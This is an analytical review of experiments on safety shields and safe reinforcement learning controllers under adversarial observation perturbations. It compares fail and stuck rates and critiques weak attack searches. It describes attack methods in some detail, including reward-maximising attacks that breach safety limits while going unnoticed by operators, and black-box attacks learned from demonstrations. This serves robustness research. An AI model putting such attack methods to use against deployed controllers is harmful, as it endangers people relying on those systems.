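Scarbro and Mangal found the optimised kernel with the cross-entropy method, a search that needs no gradients. It starts with a probability distribution over kernels, draws a batch of candidates and scores each by simulating the shielded system. It then shifts the distribution towards the candidates that caused the most failures and draws another batch. On TaxiNet they used ten rounds of ten candidates, with five runs per candidate, for a total of 100 kernels and 500 runs. They then used the resulting kernel, unchanged, in the 200 test runs.

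The comparison does not let the kernel change at every step, partly because that would have given Envelope and Fwd-Sampling an advantage and partly because the intervals can describe uncertainty about a number that stays the same. For example, a network might misread the left edge 2 per cent of the time on every flight, while the engineers don't know whether the rate is 2 or 5 per cent.

Envelope guards against a varying kernel, so it is more cautious than necessary when the kernel is fixed. Its score for an action was on average 0.048 below the score from beliefs that Scarbro and Mangal sampled with a varying kernel, and 0.063 below the score from beliefs they sampled with a fixed one. The difference, about 0.015, is a rough measure of the extra caution.

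Giving every shield the same kernel is also defensible. Scarbro and Mangal wanted to compare the shields under the same perception, and a network's error rates don't depend on the shield behind it. But comparing worst cases usually requires a separate search for each shield.

Scarbro and Mangal optimised the kernel against one shield and used the same kernel for the others. They explain in an appendix that this shield was Envelope wherever Envelope was feasible. They do not name the shield they used for CartPole and Refuel, where Envelope was not feasible.

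On TaxiNet and Obstacle, then, Envelope faced an attack built for it, and the other four faced a transferred attack. This bias runs against Envelope, which could have made for a very firm conclusion. Write E for Envelope, B for another shield and a_E for the kernel that does most harm to Envelope. If the search found a_E, and B still failed more often than Envelope under it, then

R(E) = F(E, a_E) < F(B, a_E) ≤ R(B),

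and Envelope would have the better worst case without anybody having to attack B separately. The chain breaks at the equals sign if the search stopped short. Envelope's worst case would then be higher than its score, by an unknown amount, up to the certificate's limit of 64 per cent on TaxiNet with β at 0.95. So the comparison of worst cases depends on how good the search was.

### The scores

The table gives the TaxiNet results at each shield's lowest-failure operating point, with 95 per cent intervals in brackets.

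| Shield | Random kernels: fail | Random kernels: stuck | Optimised kernel: fail | Optimised kernel: stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Envelope | 25.5% (20–32) | 21.5% (16–28) | 27% (21–34) | 34.5% (28–42) |
| Single-Belief | 35.5% (29–43) | 15.5% (11–21) | 37.5% (31–45) | 14% (10–20) |
| Fwd-Sampling | 26.5% (21–33) | 26.5% (21–33) | 34.5% (28–42) | 22% (16–28) |
| Observation | 8.5% (5–13) | 91.5% (87–95) | 8.5% (5–13) | 91.5% (87–95) |
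| Support-based | 9% (5–14) | 91% (86–95) | 3.5% (1–7) | 96.5% (93–99) |

Observation and the support-based shield have the lowest fail rates, but neither completed any run safely. Of the other three, Envelope fails least under both the optimised and the random kernels. Under the optimised kernel, its fail rate is 10.5 percentage points lower than Single-Belief's, with a 95 per cent interval from about 1 to 20. Its fail rate is also lower than Fwd-Sampling's, by 7.5 points under the optimised kernel and 1 point under random ones, but chance could explain either difference.

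Even those intervals are too narrow, because Scarbro and Mangal chose each threshold from the same runs they report. If three neighbouring thresholds all had a true fail rate of 30 per cent, the lowest of three 200-run estimates would average about 27 per cent. This favours every shield with a threshold, though not necessarily equally. The support-based shield has no threshold, and it blocks almost every TaxiNet run at the first step, so the kernel should hardly affect it. Yet its fail rate fell from 9 to 3.5 per cent when the kernel changed, which suggests that chance can shift these rates considerably.

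On the other tasks, again at the lowest-failure operating points, the fail and stuck rates (in per cent, random kernels first and then the optimised kernel) were:

| Shield | Obstacle | CartPole | Refuel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Envelope | 5.5/80.5, then 7.5/78.5 | too slow | too slow |
| Single-Belief | 16/52.5, then 12/56.5 | 1.5/0, then 3/0 | 0/84, then 0/58.5 |
| Fwd-Sampling | 8.5/86, then 8.5/79 | 0.5/0, then 1.5/0 | 0/100, then 0/89 |
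| Observation | 1/99, then 2/98 | 1.5/0, then 1.5/0 | 0/97.5, then 0.5/94.5 |
| Support-based | 1/99, then 2/98 | 1.5/0, then 1.5/0 | could not be built |

On CartPole, one reading is nearly enough to identify the state, so the shields differ little. On Refuel, Single-Belief appears to do better under the optimised kernel, where its stuck rate drops from 84 to 58.5 per cent. The likely cause is the rule for choosing β, which picked 0.90 under random kernels and 0.75 under the optimised one. The rule minimises failures first, however many runs get stuck, so a single failure at 0.75 under random kernels would have been enough to make it choose a stricter setting.

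### How hard the search looked

On Obstacle, Single-Belief failed in 16 per cent of runs under random kernels and 12 per cent under the optimised kernel. If the optimised kernel were close to the worst one, it should have caused more failures than random kernels. With 200 runs in each condition, the drop could be due to chance, but a strong attack would have raised the failure rate by too much for chance to hide. The pattern recurs at the more permissive thresholds. With β at 0.90, Single-Belief's failure rate fell from 30 to 25 per cent and Observation's from 12.5 to 9.5 per cent.

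A weak effect on those two shields might only mean that the attack, which targeted Envelope, transferred badly. But on Obstacle with β at 0.80, it did not raise Envelope's own fail rate, which was 20.5 per cent under random kernels and 19 per cent under the optimised one. On TaxiNet the effect depended on the threshold. With β at 0.90, the optimised kernel raised Envelope's fail rate from 25.5 to 33.5 per cent. With β at 0.95, the rate was about a third under random kernels and 27 per cent under the optimised one. Averaged over the two settings, it was about 30 per cent under both random and optimised kernels.

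The small size of the search helps to explain this. A TaxiNet kernel has 256 entries, of which 240 are free to vary because each state's probabilities must add up to one. The search tried 100 kernels, too few to vary even half of the free entries one at a time.

It also judged each kernel on very little evidence. With five runs, a candidate can only score 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 per cent. Suppose all ten candidates in a batch have a true fail rate of 30 per cent. The chance that a given one fails in at least three of its five runs is

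10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² + 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ = 0.163,

and the chance that at least one of the ten does so is

1 − (1 − 0.163)^10 = 0.83.

So in about five batches out of six, the search would move towards a kernel that seems at least twice as harmful as it is. A kernel that really was more harmful would be hard to identify. If one kernel had a true fail rate of 40 per cent and the other nine had 30 per cent, it would rank first in its batch about 19 per cent of the time, with ties broken at random. A blind pick would select it 10 per cent of the time.

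Some of this noise cancels out over ten rounds, since each update draws on several candidates and a harmful direction should keep reappearing. But the search may still end with a kernel little more harmful than a random one. The noise doesn't inflate the published fail rates, which come from the 200 test runs.

A bigger search would have been feasible on TaxiNet. Envelope takes 83 milliseconds per step, so 500 runs of 20 steps take about 14 minutes at most. Giving each candidate 100 runs instead of five would take less than five hours and would reduce the standard error of its score from about 20 percentage points to under 5.

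In a further TaxiNet experiment, Scarbro and Mangal varied α, the significance level of the intervals, from 0.01 to 0.30, with a new kernel optimised against Envelope at each threshold. A smaller α makes the intervals wider and gives the search more room. Single-Belief works from point estimates, so α should affect it mainly through the choice of kernel. If the search is effective, Single-Belief's fail rate should therefore rise as the intervals widen. At thresholds of 0.7 and 0.8 the results for all three shields changed only modestly. At 0.9, the lowest fail rates under the optimised kernels were 27 per cent for Envelope, 28.5 for Fwd-Sampling and 29.5 for Single-Belief. Envelope's lead over Single-Belief was 2.5 points, down from 10 in the main experiment, and its stuck rate was 19.5 per cent against 0.5 for Single-Belief. Each fail rate is the best from eight values of α, which flatters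 all three shields.

For some systems, analysts can avoid noisy scoring. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) finds the largest deviation from the expected kernel at which a policy's performance stays above a chosen level. An inner optimisation finds the worst result for a given size of deviation. Allowing a larger deviation can never improve the worst result, so an outer search can converge on the critical size. The method works on problems with tens of thousands of states, far more than Refuel has. However, one variant represents the policy as a finite-state controller, which has a fixed list of memory states and rules for moving between them. A DQN that reads the whole history, combined with a shield that tracks continuous probabilities, is not a finite-state controller, so analysts would have to approximate it as one before applying that variant.

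### When finishing counts too

Scarbro and Mangal's other rule picks the threshold at which each shield completes the most runs safely. On TaxiNet it puts Single-Belief first.

| Shield | Random kernels: fail/stuck/safe | Optimised kernel: fail/stuck/safe |
|---|---|---|
| Single-Belief | 36/1/63 | 38.5/1.5/60 |
| Fwd-Sampling | 39/1/60 | 42.5/2.5/55 |
| Envelope | 25.5/21.5/53 | 35/9.5/55.5 |
| Observation | 64/0/36 | 69/0/31 |
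| Support-based | 9/91/0 | 3.5/96.5/0 |

The 95 per cent intervals for the safe rate under the optimised kernel are 53 to 67 for Single-Belief and 48 to 63 for Envelope, so Single-Belief's lead is uncertain. Under random kernels the lead is 10 points. Single-Belief also wins on Obstacle, by a wider margin, with a safe rate under the optimised kernel of 46 per cent, compared with 39.5 for Fwd-Sampling and 32 for Envelope. The biggest reversal is on Refuel, where Observation under random kernels was stuck in 97.5 per cent of runs at β = 0.90 but in none at 0.50, where it finished 97 per cent safely and failed in 3 per cent. Without a row for the unshielded controller, it is unclear whether Observation did anything useful at that setting or simply let the controller act as it would have anyway.

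Single-Belief's two TaxiNet results under random kernels show that the lowest-failure rule can be fragile. With β at 0.90, Single-Belief failed in 72 of 200 runs and got stuck in two. With β at 0.95, it failed in 71 and got stuck in 31. The rule selects 0.95, which has one fewer failure but 29 more stuck runs. An operator would be unlikely to make that trade on this evidence, and the published lowest-failure comparison makes Single-Belief look less usable than it is.

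Which shield to prefer depends on how bad it is to get stuck. Under the optimised TaxiNet kernel, Envelope at 0.95 has 11.5 fewer failures per hundred runs than Single-Belief at 0.90, but 33 more stuck runs. Single-Belief is the better choice if a stuck run is more than about a third as bad as a failure. A pilot aboard an aircraft can take over when the shield stops, which makes getting stuck less serious and might well rule out Single-Belief.

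A harder test for Envelope is whether it stops the dangerous runs. For comparison, a hypothetical operator uses Single-Belief at 0.90 and cancels some trips at random before they start, until as many trips go unfinished as under Envelope. The right-hand column shows the results this operator would get, calculated from the published rates.

| Task and kernel | Envelope at its lowest-failure setting: fail/safe | Single-Belief with random cancellations: fail/safe |
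|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet, random | 25.5/53 | 28.5/50 |
| TaxiNet, optimised | 27/38.5 | 25.6/39.9 |
| Obstacle, random | 5.5/14 | 8.1/11.4 |
| Obstacle, optimised | 7.5/14 | 7.6/13.9 |

Envelope does about 3 points better under random kernels and no better under the optimised ones, and all of these gaps are within sampling error. Its lower fail rate is real, but it could come simply from stopping more often, and these results don't show that Envelope recognises danger any better than Single-Belief does. Envelope might still be more useful in practice if its stops tend to come when a pilot can see that something is wrong, but the simulations don't measure that.

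### The version of April 2026

Scarbro and Mangal published an earlier version of the experiment in April 2026. In that version, they searched for the kernel that left the fewest safe runs, so a stuck run counted as a success for the adversary. The random condition drew new error rates at every step, instead of once per run as in the later version. These are the fail and stuck rates on TaxiNet at the lowest-failure operating points in both versions.

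| Shield | April, random | April, optimised | Later, random | Later, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Envelope | 40/32 | 37/40 | 25.5/21.5 | 27/34.5 |
| Single-Belief | 44/12 | 48/8 | 35.5/15.5 | 37.5/14 |
| Fwd-Sampling | 43/24 | 42/28 | 26.5/26.5 | 34.5/22 |

The change in the adversary's goal is unlikely to explain all of these differences, because the fail rates also fell by 8 to 16 points in the random condition, where there is no adversary. The new way of drawing kernels may account for some of that fall. The April version drew a kernel independently at each step, which gives the readings the same probabilities as one fixed kernel, the average of all the possible ones. Its "random" test was therefore in effect a test of the average kernel. In the later version, each run has its own kernel, and some kernels are much easier for a shield to handle than others. Still, drops as large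 as Envelope's, from 40 to 25.5 per cent, suggest that something else changed too, such as the controller or the code.

The April adversary had some success against Envelope by its own standard, as Envelope's safe rate fell from 28 to 23 per cent. Stuck runs increased and failures fell slightly. Single-Belief's safe rate was 44 per cent in both conditions.

Envelope had the lowest fail rate of the three in all four columns, which is some evidence that the order is not due to chance. Its margin over Single-Belief ranged from 4 to 11 points. In April, however, it did worse than Single-Belief would have done with random cancellations. If the operator had used Single-Belief under random kernels and cancelled trips at random until 32 per cent ended unfinished, 34 per cent would have failed, compared with 40 per cent for Envelope.

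### The conformal shield

In a separate test, Scarbro and Mangal compared three of their shields with the conformal shield of Scarbro and colleagues, which permits an action only if it is acceptable in every state in a predicted set. They used simulated taxiing images from the earlier conformal study, so the scores are not comparable with the main TaxiNet results. The conformal shield has a confidence level κ instead of β, and they tested κ values of 0.95, 0.99 and 0.995.

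The shields need different inputs, since the conformal shield reads a set of states and the others read a single estimate. To keep the comparison fair, Scarbro and Mangal take both from the same network. At each step they draw an estimate from the kernel, then draw a set from those that the network produced for the same true state and the same estimate. Fail and stuck rates at the lowest-failure operating points were:

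| Shield | Random kernels | Optimised kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal | 12.5/85.5 | 15.5/84 |
| Envelope | 32/46 | 39/41 |
| Fwd-Sampling | 48/26 | 47/29 |
| Single-Belief | 47/15 | 56/3 |

Most of the runs that the conformal shield didn't stop ended in failure, although it seems by far the safest shield when all runs are counted. Under random kernels, it didn't stop 29 of 200 runs, and 25 of those failed. Under the optimised kernel, 31 of the 32 runs it didn't stop failed. Lowering κ to 0.95 removed all the stuck runs and brought the fail rate to about 75 per cent in both conditions. Single-Belief again had the highest safe rate of the four, at 38 and 41 per cent.

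This test did not attack the conformal sets directly, as Scarbro and Mangal acknowledge. The optimised kernel changes how often each estimate occurs, and the sets change only because each one is paired with an estimate. A direct attack would also choose which sets appear. For example, it could leave out the true state at the edge of the taxiway, or make every set so wide that the aircraft never moves. The rise from 12.5 to 15.5 per cent is therefore weak evidence that conformal sets hold up under attack.

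The caption to these results gives 200 runs for every entry, but some of the published figures fit 100 better. Single-Belief's fail rate of 47 per cent has a published interval of 37 to 57, which is right for 100 runs, whereas 200 would give 40 to 54. The conformal shield's intervals do fit 200. With 200 runs, about half of all rates should also end in .5, and the conformal shield's often do. The other three shields have nine distinct settings in the published table, and all their fail and stuck rates are whole numbers, which would happen by chance about once in 260,000 times with 200 runs. They very probably had 100 runs each. With 100 runs per shield, Envelope's 17-point lead over Single-Belief under the optimised kernel has an interval of roughly 3 to 31, which still excludes zero.

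### Which conclusions survive

Scarbro and Mangal's case for remembering past readings holds up well on TaxiNet and Obstacle. At its best setting under the optimised TaxiNet kernel, Single-Belief finished 60 per cent of runs safely, compared with 31 per cent for Observation, a gap far too wide for chance or threshold selection to explain. The finding that the support-based shield collapses on TaxiNet is also secure, because it follows from the model's empty winning region and doesn't depend on an attack. Scarbro and Mangal recommend Single-Belief as the best of the shields that need little computation, and the α experiment and the random-cancellation comparison both strengthen that recommendation.

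The finding that the shields are equivalent on CartPole is well supported for random kernels. Whether it holds under attack is still open, because the attack's target on CartPole is unknown and the search may have been as weak as it was on TaxiNet.

Scarbro and Mangal describe Envelope as a tool for small models with ambiguous readings and accept that it is "not a universal replacement for simpler shields", but they also call it the strongest robust option. At the lowest-failure setting, it fails less often than Single-Belief under the kernels they tried, most clearly on Obstacle with random kernels, where the rates were 5.5 and 16 per cent. If "robust" refers to the worst kernel within the intervals, however, the experiment doesn't establish which shield is stronger. On TaxiNet with β at 0.95, Envelope's worst-case failure rate is between about 34 and 64 per cent, while Single-Belief's is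 above 37 per cent with no certified upper bound.

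## Training against one attacker and testing against another

The kernel that Scarbro and Mangal optimised stays the same throughout a run. An attacker who watches the aircraft and picks a new false reading for every frame has far more options, and a search of 100 candidates would cover very few of them. But such an attacker can learn by trial and error, as the controller did.

### The system as the attacker's environment

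*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the usual model, the state-adversarial Markov decision process. When the true state is s, the attacker shows the controller a false state ŝ from a permitted set B(s). The controller chooses an action based on ŝ, but that action moves the aircraft from its true state s.

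If the controller no longer changes, its response to each false reading is simply part of how the world works. The attacker then has an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem, in which a move consists of choosing a false reading. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, give the probability that showing ŝ takes the system from s to s′ as

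p̂(s′ | s, ŝ) = Σ π(a | ŝ) p(s′ | s, a), summed over actions a,

where π is the controller's probability of choosing a, and p describes how the system moves. They prove that a best attack always exists and that it doesn't need to be random.

A shield fits into the same formula if π describes the action the shield outputs. Some shields, such as Single-Belief and Envelope, keep information from earlier readings. For these shields, the attacker's state must include the shield's beliefs as well as the aircraft's position, which makes the problem larger but doesn't change its form.

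Let W(s, t) be the highest probability of failure that the attacker can achieve from s with t steps left. It is 1 after a failure and 0 if time runs out first. Otherwise

W(s, t) = max Σ p̂(s′ | s, ŝ) W(s′, t − 1), over every ŝ in B(s).

Suppose that, near the edge, one false reading has a 10 per cent chance of sending the aircraft immediately onto the grass and otherwise returns it to the centre, where the attacker can do no harm. A second reading can't cause an immediate failure, but has an 80 per cent chance of moving the aircraft to the very edge, where the attacker succeeds half the time. An attacker who thinks one frame ahead chooses the first reading, but one who solves the equation chooses the second and succeeds 40 per cent of the time. Reinforcement learning approximates the solution when there are too many states to calculate it exactly.

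Finding the best controller is harder, and Zhang and colleagues prove that one may not exist. Suppose an attacker can make the left edge look like the right edge and vice versa. A controller that always turns right is safe at the left edge but certain to fail at the right edge, and one that always turns left has the opposite problem. Any compromise does worse than one of these two at some position, so no controller is best from every position. The proof covers controllers that use only the current reading, and one with memory might do better.

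In practice, designers train the attacker and the controller in turns. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) trains an attacker against a fixed controller, then trains the controller against that fixed attacker. Repeating the two steps keeps the attack up to date as the controller changes. But since there may be no best controller to settle on, the finished one has been trained only against the attackers that came up along the way.

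### What the attacker tries to maximise

Liu and colleagues study controllers that learn to earn as much reward as possible while keeping a separate quantity, cost, below a limit. Cost rises when a simulated robot breaks a safety rule, such as a speed limit. These controllers have no shield, so their safety depends entirely on what they learned. They read a list of numbers describing the robot's state, and the attacker may change each number by at most ε. Attacks on them have four main objectives:

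- Random noise draws a false reading from the permitted range without any aim.
- Maximal action difference (MAD) picks the reading that changes the controller's choice of action most.
- Maximum cost (MC) picks the reading that leads to the highest predicted cost.
- Maximum reward (MR) picks the reading that leads to the highest predicted reward.

In Liu and colleagues' MC and MR attacks, a critic network Q(s, a) predicts the total future cost (for MC) or reward (for MR) of taking action a in state s. The attacker searches for the ŝ that maximises the average of Q(s, a) over the actions the controller would take on seeing ŝ.

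An attacker can make a controller unsafe by raising its reward. Suppose a drone gets more reward for flying faster and has learned to stay just under a speed limit. If the attacker makes its speed look lower than it is, the drone speeds up, gets more reward and breaks the limit. An attack that only disturbs its actions may make it wobble and slow down, which is safer. More generally, no safe controller gets more reward than the best safe one, so any attack that pushes the reward above that level must also push the cost above the limit. Such an attack also attracts less attention, because an operator who monitors performance sees nothing wrong.

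On Ant-Run, where a simulated four-legged robot runs between two boundaries, the MR attack raised the mean reward of ordinary controllers from 703 to 714 and their cost from 1.3 to 121. The MC attack raised the cost only to 66. MAD generally failed to raise costs, and on Car-Circle, where a car drives in circles within a safe zone, it did less harm than random noise. Liu and colleagues therefore also tested an adaptive version, AMAD, which interferes only when the predicted cost is already high. MR was not the strongest attack on Drone-Circle, where it caused a cost of 20, compared with 29 for AMAD, and cut the reward from 707 to 122.

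By definition, no attack should cause more cost than MC, but MR did on Ant-Run, so the MC attack in these tests fell well short of the true maximum. It follows the gradient of a learned critic, which can be wrong. The critic also assumes that the controller will see unaltered readings from the next step on, so the attack plans only one frame ahead. This shortfall weakens Liu and colleagues' guarantee that a controller which stays within its limit under the MC attack is safe under every attack with the same ε. The guarantee holds for the exact MC attack, and the tests used only an approximation.

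They also prove an upper bound on the cost under any attack, based on how sharply the controller's choices change with its readings. The bound is too loose to help much. With the common discount factor of 0.99, it exceeds the largest possible cost whenever the attack can shift the controller's action probabilities by more than about 0.25 percentage points.

### Seven ways to train, three ways to attack

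Liu and colleagues trained controllers in seven ways. One was ordinary training, and another added random noise. In two, they trained the controller under MC or MR attacks, updating the attacker as the controller changed and gradually raising ε. The other three added a smoothness penalty for acting differently on a false reading than on the true one, with MAD, MC or MR generating the false readings. The table gives the mean cost per run on two of the six tasks. In both training and testing, ε was 0.025 for Drone-Run and 0.05 for Car-Circle.

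| Training | Drone-Run: AMAD | Drone-Run: MC | Drone-Run: MR | Car-Circle: AMAD | Car-Circle: MC | Car-Circle: MR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.8 | 79.0 | 78.8 | 21.9 | 38.6 | 89.2 |
| Random noise | 31.4 | 0.04 | 33.3 | 41.9 | 70.9 | 95.2 |
| Smoothness, MAD | 33.3 | 52.4 | 42.8 | 7.5 | 126.3 | 94.2 |
| Smoothness, MC | 0.8 | 23.0 | 21.5 | 0.1 | 91.1 | 87.6 |
| Smoothness, MR | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 99.3 | 83.9 |
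| MC attack | 0 | 3.0 | 13.5 | 0 | 1.4 | 9.0 |
| MR attack | 0 | 3.6 | 6.6 | 0 | 2.2 | 1.7 |

Each column is an attack method that the tester applies afresh to every controller, so these are not transferred attacks. The controllers' ranking still changes a lot from column to column. The drone trained with smoothness and MR scores zero because it barely moves. Leaving it aside, the noise-trained drone ranks fifth of six under AMAD, first under MC and fourth under MR. Its near-perfect score under MC is misleading, since MR caused a cost of 33 within the same budget. The MC attack also cut its reward from 343 to 265, so the attack may have just slowed the drone down. On Car-Circle, all three smoothness penalties appear to improve on ordinary training under AMAD, but they are all more than twice as bad as ordinary training under MC.

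Training under MC or MR attacks works best overall, but on Car-Circle it reduces the reward without an attack by nearly 40 per cent. Choosing between MC and MR is harder, as the mean costs on all six tasks show.

| Task (ε) | MC-trained, under MC | MR-trained, under MC | MC-trained, under MR | MR-trained, under MR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run (0.05) | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Drone-Run (0.025) | 3.00 | 3.58 | 13.48 | 6.62 |
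| Ant-Run (0.025) | 2.21 | 0.96 | 5.30 | 1.56 |
| Car-Circle (0.05) | 1.44 | 2.21 | 8.99 | 1.66 |
| Drone-Circle (0.025) | 0.88 | 6.77 | 11.16 | 2.44 |
| Ant-Circle (0.025) | 1.90 | 5.72 | 9.00 | 3.00 |

Someone who tested with only one attacker, whether MC or MR, would pick the controller trained against that attacker on five of the six tasks. This is a real example of the reversed ranking described earlier. Some of the gaps are tiny, and each figure averages only five trained controllers with 50 runs each, but the larger gaps, such as those on Drone-Circle, follow the same pattern.

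Averaged over the six tasks, controllers do better against the attack they were trained on. The MC-trained controllers have a mean cost of 1.6 under MC and 8.0 under MR. Part of that rise is because MR is the stronger attack, but the mean cost of ordinary controllers rises by only about a quarter, from 76 under MC to 96 under MR. The MR-trained controllers have a mean cost of 2.6 under MR and 3.2 under MC. They are the better choice if the worse of the two results matters most, because their worse result is lower than that of the MC-trained controllers on every task except Car-Run, where both are close to zero.

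### When a network learns the attack

Image classifiers provide a more extreme example. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the simplest gradient attack, which Schott and colleagues describe as a single gradient step. It usually changes every pixel by the full ε, up or down, in whichever direction increases the error. Training on such images takes little computation because each one needs only one extra gradient calculation. Wong, Rice and Kolter reported in *Fast Is Better than Free* (2020) that this training can collapse suddenly. The network stays accurate under FGSM, but its accuracy under an iterative attack such as projected gradient descent drops to almost zero.

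An image with a single pixel shows how this can happen. If ε is 8, FGSM changes the pixel only by +8 or −8. A network can learn to give the right answer at −8, 0 and +8 but the wrong one at +4, and training against FGSM will never expose the error. An attack that moves two units at a time reaches +4 on its second step.

Wong and colleagues started each attack from a random point and stopped training when accuracy under an iterative attack fell. Later in 2020, Andriushchenko and Flammarion added a penalty that keeps the gradient pointing in a similar direction throughout the permitted range, which makes a single step a better guide to the whole range. Such remedies make single-step training usable, but designers still need a stronger attack to check whether the remedies worked.

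The MC-trained controllers did not fail in this way. Their mean cost rose to 8 under an unfamiliar attack, five times their cost under the familiar one but still far below the 96 of ordinary controllers.

### An attack learned from safe behaviour

MC and MR are the same kind of attack, since both are guided by critics. A different kind would be a more demanding test. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports such an attack on controllers that Liu and colleagues had released.

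The attacker can't see inside the controller or query it in advance. It has 20 recordings of safe runs and a simulator for the same task, and during the attack it can read and alter what the controller observes. From the recordings, the attacker trains a model that predicts the next observation after each action. In the simulator, it trains its own controller and a network that distinguishes observations in the safe recordings from those its own controller encounters. The network's output serves as a danger score because it is high where the safe controller doesn't go. At each step of the attack, the attacker searches for the false reading that would lead its own controller to the predicted observation with the highest danger score. It then shows that reading to the real controller, which will probably respond similarly.

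Fan and colleagues tested the attack on five simulated tasks, using three values of ε for each. The table shows the mean number of steps per run at which the robot broke a rule, for the largest ε reported for each task.

| Task | ε | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarCircle | 0.20 | 1.1 | 124.8 |
| CarRun | 0.20 | 0.1 | 256.6 |
| DroneRun | 0.20 | 0.0 | 256.1 |
| DroneCircle | 0.05 | 0.2 | 54.8 |
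| MetaDrive (driving) | 0.007 | 0.01 | 11.9 |

Runs last up to 300 steps, or 1,001 on MetaDrive. The attack did more harm than random noise in 12 of the 15 combinations of task and ε. In seven of those 12, it also did more harm than MC and MR, which use the controller's own critics. With that extra information, MC and MR could have done at least as well if they had searched properly, so the seven results are also evidence that MC and MR are weak attacks.

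On DroneCircle, raising ε further eventually reduced the total number of violations because the drone's runs ended sooner. As ε rose from 0.01 to 0.20, the share of runs that ended early went from 4 to 94 per cent, and violations per step nearly tripled. A tester who reported only the total would wrongly conclude that the attack got weaker, just as a high stuck rate can make a dangerous shield look safe.

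Of the tasks here, only MetaDrive has anything like a shield, a speed filter that adjusts the network's commands. All three MetaDrive results are among the seven in which the attack beat MC and MR. The MAD attacks in the comparison took gradients through the network but not through the filter, so they were not adaptive attacks on the whole system. Fan and colleagues give no results with the filter removed, so its effect is unknown.

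They also attacked Liu and colleagues' hardened controllers, none of which had met this attack in training. These are the mean violations per run with ε at 0.10, after the attacker retrained its models for each controller:

| Training | CarCircle | DroneCircle | DroneRun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.8 | 43.2 | 65.6 |
| Random noise | 71.9 | 46.7 | 259.2 |
| MR attack | 66.6 | 29.1 | 210.3 |
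| MC attack | 65.1 | 43.2 | 108.2 |
| Smoothness, MAD | 56.1 | 15.3 | 28.6 |
| Smoothness, MC | 0.8 | 9.9 | 0.0 |
| Smoothness, MR | 31.3 | 13.8 | excluded |

This order is close to the reverse of the one Liu and colleagues found. In their Car-Circle tests, the MC-trained controllers had a cost of 1.4 under the MC attack, while those trained with both smoothness and MC had a cost of 91. Under the demonstration-guided attack, the corresponding figures are 65 and 0.8. Testing with random noise would not have revealed these weaknesses, because the controllers trained with noise or under attack had only 0.1 to 15 violations on CarCircle under noise of the same size, compared with 48 for the ordinary controller.

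I would not conclude from this that smoothness penalties are the better defence. Fan and colleagues tested one controller per entry, whereas Liu and colleagues averaged five. Fan and colleagues also used an ε of 0.10, which is twice the value that Liu and colleagues list for training cars and four times the value for drones. If the scales match, these controllers faced a larger attack as well as an unfamiliar one. In a separate test of 20 runs, random noise caused 129 violations in the ordinary drone, about twice as many as the attack did, so its worst case is much higher than the 65.6 in the DroneRun column. Its apparent advantage over the MC-trained and MR-trained drones may therefore not be real. The zero for smoothness and MC in that column is also less impressive than it looks, because smoothness penalties came with a drop in reward, in one DroneRun case from 1,137 to 553 without any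 attack.

Driving more slowly also helped. Controllers trained by another method, FOCOPS, earned 7 to 15 per cent less reward on CarRun and had no violations with ε at 0.10 or below, even when the attacker could use their gradients. At 0.20 they had 29 to 68 violations, compared with 257 for the ordinary controller. This fits a proof by Liu and colleagues that the best controller for a task like this usually operates right at its cost limit, where a small error is enough to push it over.

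### Attacks on a team

The order doesn't always depend on the attack. In *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026) attacked teams of cooperating controllers that had no shield and had not trained against an attack. Their attacker knew the state of the whole system and had the controllers' networks and critics, but could alter only some controllers' observations.

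When one agent in a team misbehaves, the others may compensate. The MinMax attack accounts for this by choosing the actions for the compromised agents that do the most harm after the other agents make their best small correction. It then searches for false readings that make the compromised agents take those actions. MinMax-C uses the cost critic, and MinMax-R uses the reward critic. The table shows the mean cost when six agents control a simulated robot hand turning an object, with three agents compromised and ε at 0.06.

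| Training method | No attack | Random | MAD | MC | MR | MinMax-C | MinMax-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO-Lag | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 18.6 | 9.4 | 21.4 | 12.9 |
| WCMASAC | 7.2 | 8.1 | 16.2 | 20.8 | 15.8 | 26.3 | 23.6 |
| HASAC-Lag | 26.9 | 46.9 | 39.7 | 42.2 | 46.7 | 46.8 | 50.1 |
| MACPO | 66.1 | 128.8 | 97.6 | 122.6 | 117.9 | 129.8 | 122.5 |

The four methods rank in the same order under all six attacks as they do without an attack, but the size of the gaps between them depends on the attack. Under random noise or MAD, MAPPO-Lag appears immune, but under MinMax-C it is only slightly better than WCMASAC.

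Zhu and colleagues describe the costs caused by MinMax as substantially higher than those of the other attacks. One of its two versions causes the highest cost in all 12 combinations of training method and number of compromised agents, which is hard to attribute to luck. But its lead over the best rival is always smaller than the spread they report for its own results. Against MACPO with three agents compromised, the cost is 128.8 under random noise and 129.8 under MinMax. The rewards differ more clearly, falling from 526 to 497 under noise but rising to 538 under MinMax-C, so an operator who monitored only the reward would be more likely to notice the noise.

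Zhu and colleagues also found that with two or three agents compromised, the attack worked best with ε around 0.06 and sometimes did less harm with a larger ε. A larger ε can't make the strongest possible attack weaker, so in those cases the search must have missed stronger attacks.

### Mixtures and held-out attacks

A designer could also train against several attacks at once. A controller trained against both MC and MR might match the better specialist under each attack, but Liu and colleagues trained against only one attack at a time and so didn't test this. Minimising the average cost across attacks lets a controller do badly under one if it does well under the others. Minimising the highest cost prevents this but may sacrifice more reward. Either way, the training covers only the attacks the designer includes. It also takes a lot of resources, and attacking a real robot during training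 can be dangerous. *Towards Robust and Safe Reinforcement Learning with Benign Off-policy Data* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) therefore presents a method that learns from ordinary data without attacking the robot.

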